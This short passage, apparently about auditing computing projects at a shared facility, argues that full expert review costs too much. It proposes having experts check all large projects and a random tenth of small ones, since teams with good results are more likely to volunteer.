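Fully evaluating every project would cost too much. At Chicago's average rate, a 200 GPU-hour project uses about $670 of computing, which would pay for very little expert time. The operator could ask every team for a one-page account and have experts evaluate all the large projects and a random tenth of the small ones. Random selection matters because teams with good results are more likely to volunteer.
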